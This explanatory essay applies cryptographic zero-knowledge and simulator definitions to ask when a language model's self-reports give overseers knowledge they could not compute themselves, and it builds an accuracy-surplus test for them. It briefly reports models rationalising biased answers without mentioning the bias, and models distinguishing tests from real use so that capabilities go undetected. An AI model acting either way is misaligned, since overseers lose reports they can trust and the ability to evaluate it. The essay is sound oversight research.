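# Machine self-knowledge as output that no efficient outside simulator could reproduce

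## What is a self-report, and why does computation matter?

A self-report is a statement that a language model makes about how it would behave, what is happening inside it, or why it gave a certain answer. Language models are the AI programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The people who train and supervise them would like to use self-reports as evidence, which requires the reports to be accurate. It is a separate question whether a self-report gives an overseer anything that the overseer could not have worked out without asking. Cryptographers ask a similar question about messages, and they have a precise test for it. A message conveys knowledge only if its receiver could not have produced it alone with limited computation. Whether this test carries over to machines depends on how a model produces its output.

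### How a model produces text

Zakharova's *Missing the Subject* describes language models as statistical models of the distribution of tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. A model consists mostly of a long list of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which normally stay fixed while people use the model. To extend a text, a computer runs the tokens so far through many layers of arithmetic that use the weights. One such run is called a forward pass, and the intermediate numbers it produces are called activations. The pass ends with a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. A sampling rule uses the scores to pick one token, the computer adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats.

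The simplest sampling rule, greedy decoding, always takes the token with the highest score. Most chatbots leave some room for chance. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe the procedure that most current software follows:

next token = the token i with the largest value of ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the score of token i, gᵢ is a random-looking number, and T is the temperature, which controls how much the random part counts. An algorithm generates the numbers gᵢ from a single starting number, the seed. The same seed produces the same numbers, and therefore the same choices.

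Many current models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they give a final answer. These steps are ordinary tokens from the same cycle, and every later token depends on them. The activations never appear in the text, so a reader of the chain of thought sees only part of the computation that led to the answer.

### Three kinds of self-report

Each self-report has a target fact, which is the fact about the model that the report should describe accurately. Some target facts are much easier to check than others.

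Some self-reports are predictions of the model's own behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations. The target fact is what the model does when it is actually put in the situation, so checking the prediction takes little more than a second run.

Other self-reports describe what is happening inside the model. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey took an activation pattern for a concept, such as writing in capital letters, added it to a model's activations during an unrelated query, and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The experimenter knows what the model should report only because the experimenter added the pattern.

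In the remaining kind of self-report, a model explains why it did something. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites work by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained models to give each feature in a classification problem a randomly chosen importance, then asked the models how much each feature counted. The correct answers were known because the researchers had set them. Outside such experiments, the reasons for an output are much harder to establish, and a fluent explanation can be wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* mentions tests in which a bias had shaped the models' answers, but the models generally rationalised those answers without mentioning the bias.

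A self-report can be correct without being based on the model's inner workings. Lindsey gives the example of a model that describes itself as "a transformer-based language model" (the transformer is the standard design for such systems). The description is true, but the model learned it in training, as it might have learned the capital of France. An outsider could give the same description. Here, an outsider is any person, program or other model that tries to state the target fact without asking the model.

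### A report with no entropy

Let θ stand for the weights, x for the whole input (including any instructions from the developer that the user never sees) and r for the seed. The report R, along with any chain of thought before it, results from arithmetic on these three:

R = f(θ, x, r)

Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, expresses in bits how unsure someone remains about a quantity. If the possible values have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. Suppose that a model with given weights and a given input answers "yes" in 70% of runs and "no" in 30%. Someone who knows θ and x but not the seed then faces about 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the next answer. That uncertainty concerns the draw and reveals nothing further about the model, since the 70/30 split already follows from θ and x. For someone who also knows the seed, only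 one answer is possible:

H(R | θ, x, r) = 0

An outsider with unlimited computation who has the weights, the input and the seed also learns nothing from the report about its target fact, however accurate or sincere the report is. If T is the target fact, the mutual information I(T; R | θ, x, r) is the amount by which learning R reduces uncertainty about T for someone who already has θ, x and r. It cannot exceed the entropy of R given θ, x and r, which is zero, so it is zero too. This holds for every target fact and for all three kinds of self-report.

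In practice, the equation is not exact, because computers round numbers. Rounding means (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and on a busy server the order of the additions depends partly on which other requests the machine is processing. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that even greedy decoding can give different results between runs for this reason. Karvonen and colleagues cite an extreme case in which 1,000 greedy runs on one input gave 80 different outputs. In their own tests with a shared seed, more than 98% of tokens matched between two parties.

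Engineers can remove the rest of the variation if they control the whole system. *Vosti* (2026) points out that this includes the software that schedules requests as well as the arithmetic routines. In *EigenAI* (2026), a company's paper on reproducible inference, 10,000 runs on one type of processor matched to the last bit, but changing the processor type shifted the scores by about 10⁻⁷. So r has to include these details of execution as well as the seed, which makes the equation exact. Rounding noise, like the seed, is not a source of self-knowledge.

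Self-reports can be useful even if a model's weights, text and seed fully determine them. The rules of chess determine whether White can force a win from the opening position, so the entropy of the answer given the rules is zero, yet nobody knows the answer. Shannon entropy doesn't measure the computation needed to find it. Real outsiders have limited computation, and they often lack some of the necessary information too. A customer who reaches a model over the internet may have only the text. The developer has the weights and can record the seed, but has limited computing time for each question. Anything an outsider learns from a self-report beyond what they could work out themselves must be due to limits on their access or computation.

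An outsider who holds all three ingredients can recreate the report R exactly by running the model once. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) therefore include computation in their definition of introspection, which must be more reliable than what a third party could achieve with equal or less computation.

### Privileged access, and a test of it on people

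Philosophers have long asked a similar question about people. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), which applies the idea to language models, gives the example of hunger: you know whether you are hungry without observing your own behaviour, and other people lack that advantage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), most philosophers hold that self-knowledge is especially secure and that people sometimes gain it by a method nobody else can use. In *Self-Knowledge and Transparency*, Byrne calls the greater security "privileged access" and the exclusive method "peculiar access", and notes that neither entails the other. A model might therefore have a route to its own activations that is closed to everyone else and still describe them less accurately than an outside program does. To help an overseer, it would need privileged access, a way of knowing its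 own states that is better than any open to others. Some philosophers doubt that even people have much of this. Gilbert Ryle thought in 1949 that self-knowledge differs from knowledge of others at most in degree, because each of us is always present to observe our own behaviour.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, brought experimental evidence to this dispute. In one of their studies, passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. Such results show that people can be wrong about why they did something. The paper then discusses an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows that included outside observers, to examine whether people identify the reasons for their own behavior more accurately than others would.

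The subjects, all women, read a long file on a woman applying for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five details between copies of the file: whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the subject expected to meet her. Each subject rated the applicant on four qualities and then stated how much each detail had influenced each rating. The observers, who never saw a file, answered general questions, such as how knowing that someone was physically attractive would affect how much they liked that person. Since the details varied systematically, the experimenters could calculate the true average effect of each one and compare it with what both groups had said.

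| Rating | Correlation of subjects' reports with true effects | Correlation of subjects' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |

The subjects were very accurate about the intelligence ratings, but so were the observers, whose guesses correlated .98 with the true effects. On the other ratings, the subjects' accuracy was close to zero or worse, and the observers did about equally badly. Nisbett and Wilson inferred that both groups were relying on shared theories about what influences people. They also proposed that a correct report should count as showing awareness only if it is more accurate than the reports of observers who have only a general description of the situation.

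The standard seems sounder than the evidence for the broad claim that people lack access to their own reasons. Each correlation compares group averages over only five details, so it could easily miss what individuals knew about themselves. The experimenters had also picked most of the combinations because they expected subjects to get them wrong. Critics later reanalysed the data with different statistical tests and found signs that subjects had some access to their reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wilson conceded in 2002 that people have privileged access to the causes of their responses to the extent that the conscious self produces those responses.

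Nisbett and Wilson allowed that people sometimes explain their own reactions better than observers do. A man who knows that he generally loathes strangers who slap him on the back can explain his reaction to one better than a bystander can. On their account, he knows an extra fact but has no special view of his own mental processes. If the bystander were told that fact, the man's advantage should disappear. This test is limited with people because nobody can hand over the full contents of a mind, but a developer can hand over everything that determines a model's output. If the model keeps an advantage over an outsider who has all of it, the explanation must lie in computation.

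### Information, not consciousness

None of this depends on whether language models are conscious. Zakharova argues that they cannot genuinely introspect, partly because they lack a persistent subject whose states the reports could describe, but accepts that one can imagine a system without such a subject that reliably reports on some of its internal states. That system would be enough for an overseer who wants information. Singh and colleagues also require more than privileged access for introspection in a strong sense, since the model must represent its own states as such. Their counterexample is a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of the activations passes a threshold. Nobody would call the rule self-aware, but an outsider without access to the activations could still learn something from its output.

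Overseers have practical reasons to care about self-reports. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, warn that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. As behaviour under test becomes a weaker guide to behaviour in real use, a dependable report of what the model would do there becomes more valuable. Asking the model is also easy. *Don't Ask* (2026) explains the appeal of numerical self-ratings this way, since they would give someone who cannot see the activations a continuous reading of an internal state. It also found that the rating question itself disturbs the state, and it advises against using a rating as a measurement until someone has shown that it tracks the state as it was before the question.

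An overseer also has to decide how much weight to give a self-report relative to other evidence. If a small program that reads only the input could have produced the same report, the report is not an independent check on that program's answer. If no efficient program could match the report, it is worth more, but the overseer may have no easy way to verify it.

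## When does a message convey knowledge, according to cryptography?

*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) introduced the cryptographic test for whether a message conveys knowledge. If Alice sends Bob a thousand random bits, he receives a thousand bits of information in Shannon's sense but no knowledge, because he could have tossed a coin a thousand times himself. Suppose she instead sends him the prime factors of a very large number that they both already have. The entropy of the answer is zero, as with the chess question, but if Bob couldn't have factored the number himself, he gains knowledge that he can use for other tasks.

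"Beyond his means" here means beyond what an efficient algorithm can compute. An algorithm is efficient if it runs in probabilistic polynomial time, meaning that it may use random coin tosses and its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. A message conveys no knowledge if an efficient algorithm, called a simulator, could have produced it, or something just as good, without the sender.

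Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the idea with a reporter considering phoning a police officer about a crime. If the reporter could sit at a typewriter and invent conversations just like the ones the officer would have, calling would be pointless. A dishonest reporter might try trick questions, so a careful officer must make sure no line of questioning would extract any knowledge. The paper also proposes a way to measure that knowledge in bits.

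### Interactive proofs

The idea grew out of work on proofs. An ordinary mathematical proof is a text that anyone can check line by line. Goldwasser and colleagues wanted to also cover proofs like those a lecturer gives in class, where the listeners can ask questions. In an interactive proof, a program called the prover exchanges messages with another program, the verifier, and tries to convince it that a statement x is true. The prover may have unlimited computing power, but the verifier must be efficient. The verifier can also toss coins whose results are hidden from the prover.

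Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, the journal version of the paper, require two properties. Both must hold for every constant k once x is long enough, where |x| is the length of x:

- Completeness: if x is true and both programs follow the rules, the verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − |x|⁻ᵏ.
- Soundness: if x is false, the verifier accepts with probability at most |x|⁻ᵏ, whatever program takes the prover's place.

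Repeating the exchange makes the chance of error as small as anyone likes. Because soundness covers every possible prover, the verifier has to trust only its own coin flips, not the prover.

The verifier's view consists of its own coin tosses ρ, the messages b₁, b₂, … that it sends and the replies a₁, a₂, … that it receives. Leaving out the coin tosses would give wrong answers about whether a message conveys knowledge. Suppose that n is the product of two large primes. The verifier uses its coin tosses to pick a random number z and sends z² mod n (the remainder when z² is divided by n), and the prover returns y, a random square root of that number modulo n. Anyone could fake these two messages by choosing y first and squaring it, so an eavesdropper learns nothing from them. But the verifier also knows z. Since z² and y² leave the same remainder, n divides (z − y)(z + y), and with probability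 1/2 the greatest common divisor of z − y and n is one of the two primes, which gives the verifier the factorisation.

Anything else the receiver already has matters for the same reason. The 1989 definition therefore gives both the verifier and the simulator an extra input, H, which stands for the verifier's prior knowledge or a record of its earlier conversations.

### The definition of zero knowledge

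A prover P is zero-knowledge if this condition holds:

for every efficient verifier V* there is an efficient simulator S such that, for every true statement x and every H, the output of S(x, H) is indistinguishable from the view of V* when it interacts with P on x and H

The simulator has no contact with the prover. To make "indistinguishable" precise, Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a judge who receives a sample, either a real view or a simulated one, and answers 0 or 1. Cryptographers now usually call the judge a distinguisher. Its advantage is the difference between how often it answers 1 on real views and how often it does so on simulated ones:

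advantage of D = | Pr[D(real) = 1] − Pr[D(simulated) = 1] |

Two sources are indistinguishable if no distinguisher of up to a stated size has an advantage above a stated margin ε. In the original definition, the margin shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/|x| as x gets longer.

The phrase "every efficient verifier" includes verifiers that break the rules. Goldwasser and colleagues give an example in which the prover wants to show that a number y has no square root modulo m. The verifier prepares a list of numbers, tossing a coin for each to choose between a random square z² and the product z²y. The prover must identify the squares. An honest verifier learns nothing from the answers because it already knows which entries are squares. A dishonest one could put 42 in the list and find out whether 42 has a square root modulo m. Goldwasser and colleagues knew of no efficient way to compute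 that without help, so they could not show that the protocol was zero-knowledge. They built a more elaborate protocol for the same statement.

### A complete example

Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, showed how widely zero-knowledge proofs apply. One of their protocols concerns graphs, and the version below follows lecture slides by Wang (2020), *Zero-Knowledge and An Epistemic Characterization of it*. A graph is a set of labelled points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. The prover and verifier both have two graphs, G₀ and G₁. The prover also has a relabelling f that turns G₀ into G₁, and wants to show that the graphs are isomorphic without revealing f. Suppose that finding f is beyond the verifier's means. Each round has four steps:

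1. The prover picks a random relabelling h, computes H = h(G₁) and sends the graph H. (This H has nothing to do with the verifier's additional input.)
2. The verifier tosses a coin and sends the result, b, which is 0 or 1.
3. If b = 1, the prover sends g = h. If b = 0, it sends g = h∘f, the relabelling that applies f and then h.
4. The verifier checks that g turns G_b into H, and rejects if it does not.

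They play n rounds, with a fresh h each time, and the verifier accepts if every check succeeds.

The protocol is complete because an honest prover can answer either challenge. When b = 1, h turns G₁ into H by construction, and when b = 0, applying f and then h turns G₀ into H. For soundness, suppose the two graphs are not isomorphic. Then H can be isomorphic to at most one of them, so the prover has no valid answer to at least one of the two challenges. Because it must send H before it sees b, it survives a round with probability at most 1/2 and n rounds with probability at most 2⁻ⁿ, which is less than one in a million for n = 20.

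The simulator has to produce the same kind of transcript without f, so it guesses the challenge in advance. It picks a random bit b′ and a random relabelling σ, computes H = σ(G_b′) and sends H to the verifier V*, which responds with a challenge b. If b = b′, σ is a valid answer, and the simulator records H, b and σ as a finished round. Otherwise, it rewinds V* to its state just before receiving H and tries again with a new b′ and σ.

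Because the two graphs are isomorphic, a random relabelling of G₀ is as likely to produce any given H as a random relabelling of G₁. H therefore gives the verifier no information about b′, so the guess is right half the time however V* chooses b. The simulator needs two attempts per round on average. It keeps the rounds it has finished, so the whole transcript takes about 2n attempts, whereas starting again from the first round after each wrong guess would take about 2ⁿ.

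The simulator's output has exactly the same distribution as a real view. In both, H is a random relabelling of the same graph, b is whatever V* chooses on seeing H, and g is chosen at random from the relabellings that turn G_b into H. If some efficient program could compute f, or any useful part of it, from a real transcript, the verifier could run that program on the simulator's output and get the same result without interacting with the prover. The verifier therefore learns nothing from the transcript that it could not have computed from the true statement alone.

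The verifier could have written the transcript itself, but the live conversation still convinces it because the prover had to commit to H before seeing a challenge that the verifier chose at random. A transcript does not establish that order. The simulator guesses the challenge first, chooses H to fit the guess, and discards the attempts where the guess was wrong. With an honest verifier, it can produce flawless transcripts even for two graphs that are not isomorphic. *A Precise Computational Approach to Knowledge* (Pass, 2006) describes how a person can use this to prove their identity to a gatekeeper, whose record of the conversation will not convince anyone else that it took place.

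### Three strengths of imitation

The simulated transcripts for graph isomorphism match the real ones exactly, so the protocol is perfectly zero-knowledge. Goldwasser and colleagues also define two weaker versions by limiting what the distinguisher can do.

| Version | Size of the samples the distinguisher may examine | Time it may take | Example of a statement with such a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
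| Perfect | unlimited | unlimited | two graphs are isomorphic |
| Statistical | polynomial | unlimited | two graphs are not isomorphic |
| Computational | polynomial | polynomial | three colours suffice for a graph, with no line joining two points of the same colour |

For statistical zero knowledge, the differences between the two sources' probabilities for each possible view must add up to a negligible amount. Computational zero knowledge allows the sources to differ completely, as long as no efficient distinguisher can tell them apart. For example, under good encryption, the encrypted versions of 0 and 1 can have no strings in common, yet nobody can tell which is which without the key or enormous computing power.

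The computational version covers far more statements. Goldreich and colleagues proved that, if secure encryption exists, every statement in the class NP has a computational zero-knowledge proof. A statement is in NP if an efficient program can check evidence for it, such as a colouring or a relabelling. If the hardest statements in NP had perfect or statistical zero-knowledge proofs, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse, which most complexity theorists think unlikely. So for most of NP, the claim that the verifier learns nothing is true only of verifiers with limited computing power. A verifier with unlimited power might be able to break the encryption and read the evidence.

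Some checks cannot be zero-knowledge. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, studied claims whose verification depends on an outside source, or oracle, such as a laboratory. Suppose an AI system has designed a molecule that passes every test, and a business partner wants to confirm this without learning the molecule's structure. In their simplified model, the test results for all possible molecules form a table of random zeros and ones with a row for each molecule, and a row of zeros means that the molecule passed everything. A cheating prover can pick any row and pretend it contains only zeros. The verifier can catch this only by looking at that row, which requires naming the molecule. In any protocol that resists cheating, the verifier therefore has a substantial chance of learning the molecule's structure. Chiesa and colleagues proved that giving both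 parties much more time does not help. The problem disappears if the laboratory digitally signs each result, because the verifier can then check the signatures without querying the laboratory about the molecule.

### Proofs of knowledge

A prover may be able to show that a statement is true without having the evidence for it. Sometimes the statement is trivially true and only the evidence matters. In certain number systems, for example, every number y is a power of a fixed number g, so nobody needs a proof that the exponent exists. A login system could still require users to show that they have the exponent for their own y. In *Zero Knowledge Proofs of Identity*, Feige, Fiat and Shamir developed identification schemes in which people prove who they are by demonstrating that they know something.

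In cryptography, a machine counts as knowing a secret if an efficient algorithm, called the extractor, can compute the secret when given access to the machine. As *Cryptographic Protocols under Quantum Attacks* (2011) puts it, "in the context of machines, we interpret knowledge via behavior".

The graph protocol has an extractor, which also works by rewinding, but it rewinds the prover. The extractor runs the prover until the prover sends H, then saves the prover's state. It sends the challenge 0 and receives a relabelling g₀ that turns G₀ into H. Then it restores the saved state, sends the challenge 1 and receives a relabelling g₁ that turns G₁ into the same H. Applying g₀ and then the reverse of g₁ turns G₀ into G₁, so the extractor has found a relabelling of the kind the prover claimed to know.

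A prover without a witness could still convince the verifier by guessing every challenge correctly. The definition in *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026), which goes back to the early 1990s, allows for this with a threshold κ, called the knowledge error. A single extractor must work for every prover that convinces the verifier with probability greater than κ. For n rounds of the graph protocol, κ is 2⁻ⁿ. Any prover that succeeds with a higher probability must reach some round in which it could have answered either challenge, and the extractor needs that round.

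Pass defends the definition by arguing that a prover could run the extractor on its own code and so compute the secret efficiently. In his summary, "A player knows only what he can feasibly compute." This standard is generous because the prover counts as knowing the secret even if it never runs the extractor or stores the secret in a recognisable form. The prover also counts as knowing everything that an efficient program could work out from the public input alone. Feige and colleagues themselves called the notion of knowledge "very fuzzy" and said it was not clear in advance what proofs of knowledge prove.

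### What the machine has and what the outsider gets

An extractor for the graph protocol recovers the relabelling, while a simulator shows that the verifier cannot learn it from the conversation. These results are compatible because a real verifier gets only one answer for each H and cannot rewind the prover to ask for the other. A real prover cannot rewind the verifier either. Extractors and simulators have powers that the real parties lack. Cryptographers use an extractor, which works on the machine, to show that the machine has certain information, and a simulator, which works without the machine, to show that the machine's output gives an outsider nothing new.

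Either can exist without the other. The prover in the graph protocol has both an extractor and a simulator, so it knows f and can prove this without revealing any of it. A prover that simply sends f also has an extractor, but nobody can simulate its message if f is hard to find. A machine that responds to a request for f with random bits is easy to simulate, but no extractor will get f from it unless f was easy to find anyway. Finally, a machine could receive the two graphs and a large number and, when asked for f, return the number's prime factors. If factoring is hard, no efficient simulator can match this output, even though the machine may know nothing about f.

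The last case matters for machine self-knowledge. A model's report could be hard to imitate for some reason unrelated to the target fact, so proving that no simulator can match it would not prove that the model has the fact. Even if an extractor can get the fact from the model, an overseer may learn nothing from the report. A definition of useful self-knowledge therefore needs one condition on the model and another on what the report adds for the overseer.

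The condition on the outsider also requires more than a failure of zero knowledge. A prover fails to be zero-knowledge if there is even one efficient verifier whose view no efficient simulator can match. That verifier may have asked very clever questions, and what it obtained may interest no one. Goldwasser and colleagues made the same point about their reporter, who might learn something new from the officer that was not "of the 'useful' kind".

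### Knowledge as truth in all possible worlds

Logicians had a well-developed theory of knowledge before cryptographers started using simulators. On the standard account, an agent knows a statement if it is true in every possible world that fits what the agent has observed. Suppose Alice tosses a coin and tells only Bob the result. Bob then knows it, but the others don't, because heads and tails both fit what they have observed.

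This account works well for hidden events but badly for hard computations, because possible worlds have trouble representing how difficult something is to work out. The factors of a number n are the same in every possible world in which the agent sees n. Fischer and Zuck (1987), in *Relative Knowledge and Belief*, point out that everyone who sees n therefore counts as knowing its factors. For the same reason, anyone who has a model's weights, input and seed would count as already knowing every self-report it will make. Pucella (2013), in *Knowledge and Security*, connects this difficulty with the problem of logical omniscience, where agents in the standard theory know all the logical consequences of what they know, however long it would take to derive them.

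Several logicians tried to build computation into the theory. Yoram Moses added the requirement that an efficient algorithm can decide, from what the agent has seen, whether the agent knows the statement. Fischer and Zuck thought this was too strict for cryptography, because a prover may be unable to compute square roots modulo n in general and still have one particular root written down. They defined knowledge relative to a program M, which examines what the agent has seen and outputs either a correct value or a question mark. The agent knows the value whenever M outputs it. This definition could express what the prover knows, but they acknowledged that it could not yet express what the verifier fails to learn.

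Halpern, Moses and Tuttle (1988), in *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Zero Knowledge*, defined interactive proofs by means of a notion they called practical knowledge, but did not find a logical formula that is true of exactly the zero-knowledge proofs. Halpern, Pass and Raman (2009), in *An epistemic characterization of zero knowledge*, found one. Wang's slides explain how it works. Let R be any efficiently checkable relation between the starting situation and a string y, such as "y is a relabelling that turns G₀ into G₁". Write G(R, t, λ) for the claim that the verifier knows it can efficiently generate a suitable y at time t with probability at least λ. A protocol is relation hiding if, for every such R, every later time t and every λ,

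G(R, t, λ) at the start of the conversation implies G(R, 0, λ − ε)

where ε is negligible. If the verifier knows that it will be able to produce y after talking to the prover, it can already produce y before they start, with almost the same probability. Halpern and colleagues proved that a proof is computationally zero-knowledge exactly when it is relation hiding.

The existence of a simulator implies relation hiding because the verifier can run the simulator at time 0 and apply to the imitated view whatever method it would have used on the real one. The method must succeed almost as often on the imitation, since otherwise checking whether it succeeded would efficiently tell the two views apart. Conversely, Halpern and colleagues take an arbitrary verifier and construct a relation whose solutions the verifier can generate after the conversation. Relation hiding then guarantees that it could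 have generated them beforehand.

The formula still uses possible worlds, since the probability λ has to hold across all the situations that look the same to the verifier. However, the verifier knows that it can produce something, so its knowledge depends on its computing power. The factors of n are the same in every possible world, but a verifier that cannot compute them lacks the ability the formula describes. Halpern and colleagues also showed that a variant of the formula characterises proofs of knowledge.

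## How can that test be applied to a model's reports about itself?

Nobody appears to have published a full version of the simulation test for self-reports, so the definition below combines existing parts in a new way. The closest existing version is Song and colleagues' definition of introspection, which considers computation but largely does not specify what the outsider may see or how large the model's advantage must be.

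### The parts of the definition

Suppose an overseer wants to know which requests a model would refuse. The overseer could show the model each request and ask, "Would you refuse this?" The definition needs a name for each part of this situation:

- M is the model, with fixed weights.
- x is an input, such as one of the requests. It comes at random from a distribution D, which represents the situations that matter to the overseer.
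- q is the question about the model, here "Would you refuse this?"
- R is the self-report, the model's answer to q.
- F(M, x) is the target fact, here whether M really refuses when it receives x as an ordinary request.
- S is an outsider. It receives x and q and tries to state F(M, x) without putting q to the model.
- A is the outsider's access, which covers anything else it receives, such as the right to send the model ordinary requests, the activations or the weights.
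- t is the outsider's budget, the amount of computation it may spend.
- ε is the margin by which the model has to beat the outsider.

Polynomial time only limits how fast running time grows with size, and a trained model has a fixed size, so an overseer needs a specific number for t. Cryptographers also set specific limits for ciphers in everyday use. Bernstein and Lange (2013) explain in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* that a cipher counts as secure for a given running time and number of queries if no algorithm within those limits breaks it with probability above ε.

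### Two versions

The look-alike version reverses the conclusion of zero knowledge. A model's reports pass if no outsider within budget t can imitate them. This means that for every such outsider S, some distinguisher of a stated size can tell the model's reports from S's with an advantage above ε.

The result depends on what the distinguisher sees. Suppose a model refuses 30% of requests and always predicts correctly which ones. An outsider could answer "yes, I would refuse" at random 30% of the time. Only 58% of its answers would be right, but a distinguisher that cannot work out which requests the model refuses could not tell them from the model's. The distinguisher should therefore also receive the target fact, which here is whether the model refuses each request. *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017), a tutorial on simulation proofs, makes a similar point about two-party computations,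 where the simulated messages must match the real ones in combination with the results of the computation, not only on their own.

Even with this correction, reports can be hard to imitate for reasons unrelated to the target fact, such as unusual phrasing or an odd pattern of mistakes.

The accuracy version compares only how often the model and the outsider are right. A model's reports pass if

Pr[R = F(M, x)] − Pr[S(x, q, A) = F(M, x)] > ε for every outsider S within budget t

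The probabilities are taken over the random choice of x and any coin tosses by the model or the outsider. The model's surplus is the difference on the left when S is the most accurate outsider within the limits. This version is a look-alike test with a single distinguisher, which checks each report against the target fact. The only change is that an outsider more accurate than the model now succeeds, even though a distinguisher could tell the two apart.

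The accuracy version also has a precedent in cryptography, a definition of secure encryption called semantic security. Lindell describes it as a comparison between two algorithms for working out some fact about a secret message. Both are given the message's length and anything else that has leaked, but only one is given the encrypted message. The encryption is secure if the other does almost as well. Cryptographers compare the two because an eavesdropper may already know something about the message, such as that it is in English, and that isn't a flaw in the encryption. Outsiders also start with some knowledge about a model. Anyone who has used a chatbot can guess that it will refuse to help build a bomb, so the model's own report that it would refuse adds very little.

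The accuracy version is usually more useful to an overseer, because a report's style does not affect the score. But passing it does not guarantee that the reports are good enough to act on. If the required margin is three points, a model that is right 55% of the time passes when the best outsider is right 50% of the time, but few overseers would rely on it. They would also want to set a minimum for Pr[R = F(M, x)] itself.

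### A case with 1,000 questions

In this invented case, an overseer draws 1,000 requests from D, asks the model whether it would refuse each one, and then checks what it does. The model's reports are right 900 times. Three outsiders answer the same questions.

| Outsider | Access | Computation | Right answers | Model's surplus over this outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only reader | the request | very little | 600 | 30 points |
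| Trained predictor | the request and records of the model's past behaviour | little per question, after a training run | 750 | 15 points |
| Copy of the model | the weights | one full run per question | 900 | 0 points |

The model's answers are the same in all three rows. If these are the best outsiders available, the surplus is 30 points for an overseer who has only the text, 15 for one who also has records of the model's behaviour, and zero for one who can run a copy of the model. An overseer with a copy could also give it the request directly and watch what happens, which should be even more accurate. If t is less than one full run of the model, the overseer can't run the copy, and the surplus returns to 15 points unless somebody finds a way to use the weights within that limit.

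With a margin of 20 points, the model passes the test against the reader but fails it against the predictor. A claim that a model "knows itself" therefore needs to specify A, t and ε, just as a claim that a cipher is secure needs to specify the attacker's limits.

Chance limits how small ε can be. With 1,000 questions and independent errors, a measured difference between two accuracies of this size could be off by about three points in either direction. Failing to find a significant difference also doesn't show that an outsider has caught up, because the experiment may have been too small. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) is a good example of how to address this. The study asked language models whether someone had altered their activations. It measured the probability that a model's detection score was higher on an altered run than on an unaltered one, for which guessing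 gives 50%. Besides finding no significant effect, it showed that the models' advantage over guessing was below 0.15 percentage points.

Reports can still be useful when the surplus is zero. Suppose the model and the outside predictor are each right on 750 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions but make their mistakes on different ones. They agree on 500 questions, and every answer they agree on is correct. Comparing the two shows the overseer which half of the answers to trust, which neither source could have shown alone. The accuracy version of the test misses this because it compares the predictor with the report, without measuring how well the predictor could do by combining the report with its own evidence.

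### Choices that change the result

Researchers differ on what access to give the outside observer. *In-Context Neurofeedback* defines "strict privileged access" against an observer who knows only the model's input and output texts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' inner workings, uses what "external behavioural analysis" can reliably recover as the standard, and concludes that models can exceed it on certain tasks under favourable conditions.

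The same reports can pass one of these standards and fail another. In the experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, models learned to give features randomly chosen importances, so no one could have guessed the right answers from common sense. But Singh and colleagues point out that the experimenters measured those importances by fitting a statistical model to the language model's choices. An outsider who could collect many choices could do the same. The models therefore had an advantage over an observer limited to one conversation, but not over one who could keep asking them to choose.

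Averaging over inputs from D is also a choice, and it avoids two problems. A zero-knowledge simulator has to succeed on every true statement. Reversing that requirement would make the test far too easy, since a model would pass if each outsider failed on at least one input. Requiring the model to beat every outsider on every input would be impossible, because on any single yes-or-no question, either the outsider that always answers "yes" or the one that always answers "no" is right.

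The average then depends heavily on D. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own answers, such as whether a number would be even. If a model gives even numbers 80% of the time, an outsider that always guesses "even" scores 80% without looking at the question. Binder and colleagues therefore counted self-prediction as a failure unless it beat this kind of guess.

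Some distributions give a model almost nothing distinctive to know about itself. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, estimated how much of the reliably measurable variation in a model's behaviour was specific to that model. The share was about 4% on a test of which subjects the model found difficult, because all the models struggled with much the same ones. It reached about 97% on tests of whether models acting as agents followed policies. A surplus near zero is therefore much weaker evidence against self-knowledge on the difficulty test than on the policy tests.

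An average can also hide large differences between topics. An average surplus of 15 points might mean 15 points everywhere, or 30 points on half the questions and none on the rest. An overseer who cares most about one kind of behaviour should calculate the surplus for that kind separately.

The phrase "every outsider" causes a less obvious problem. For any list of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, there is a program that contains the correct answers. The answers take up 125 bytes, and looking one up takes almost no time. *Formalizing Human Ignorance* (Rogaway, 2007) discusses the same difficulty with hash functions, which turn messages of any length into short strings. A good hash function should make it infeasible to find a collision, meaning two messages with the same string. Since there are more messages than strings, collisions must exist. There is therefore always a short, fast program with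 one "hardwired in", and the function is secure only because nobody knows how to write that program.

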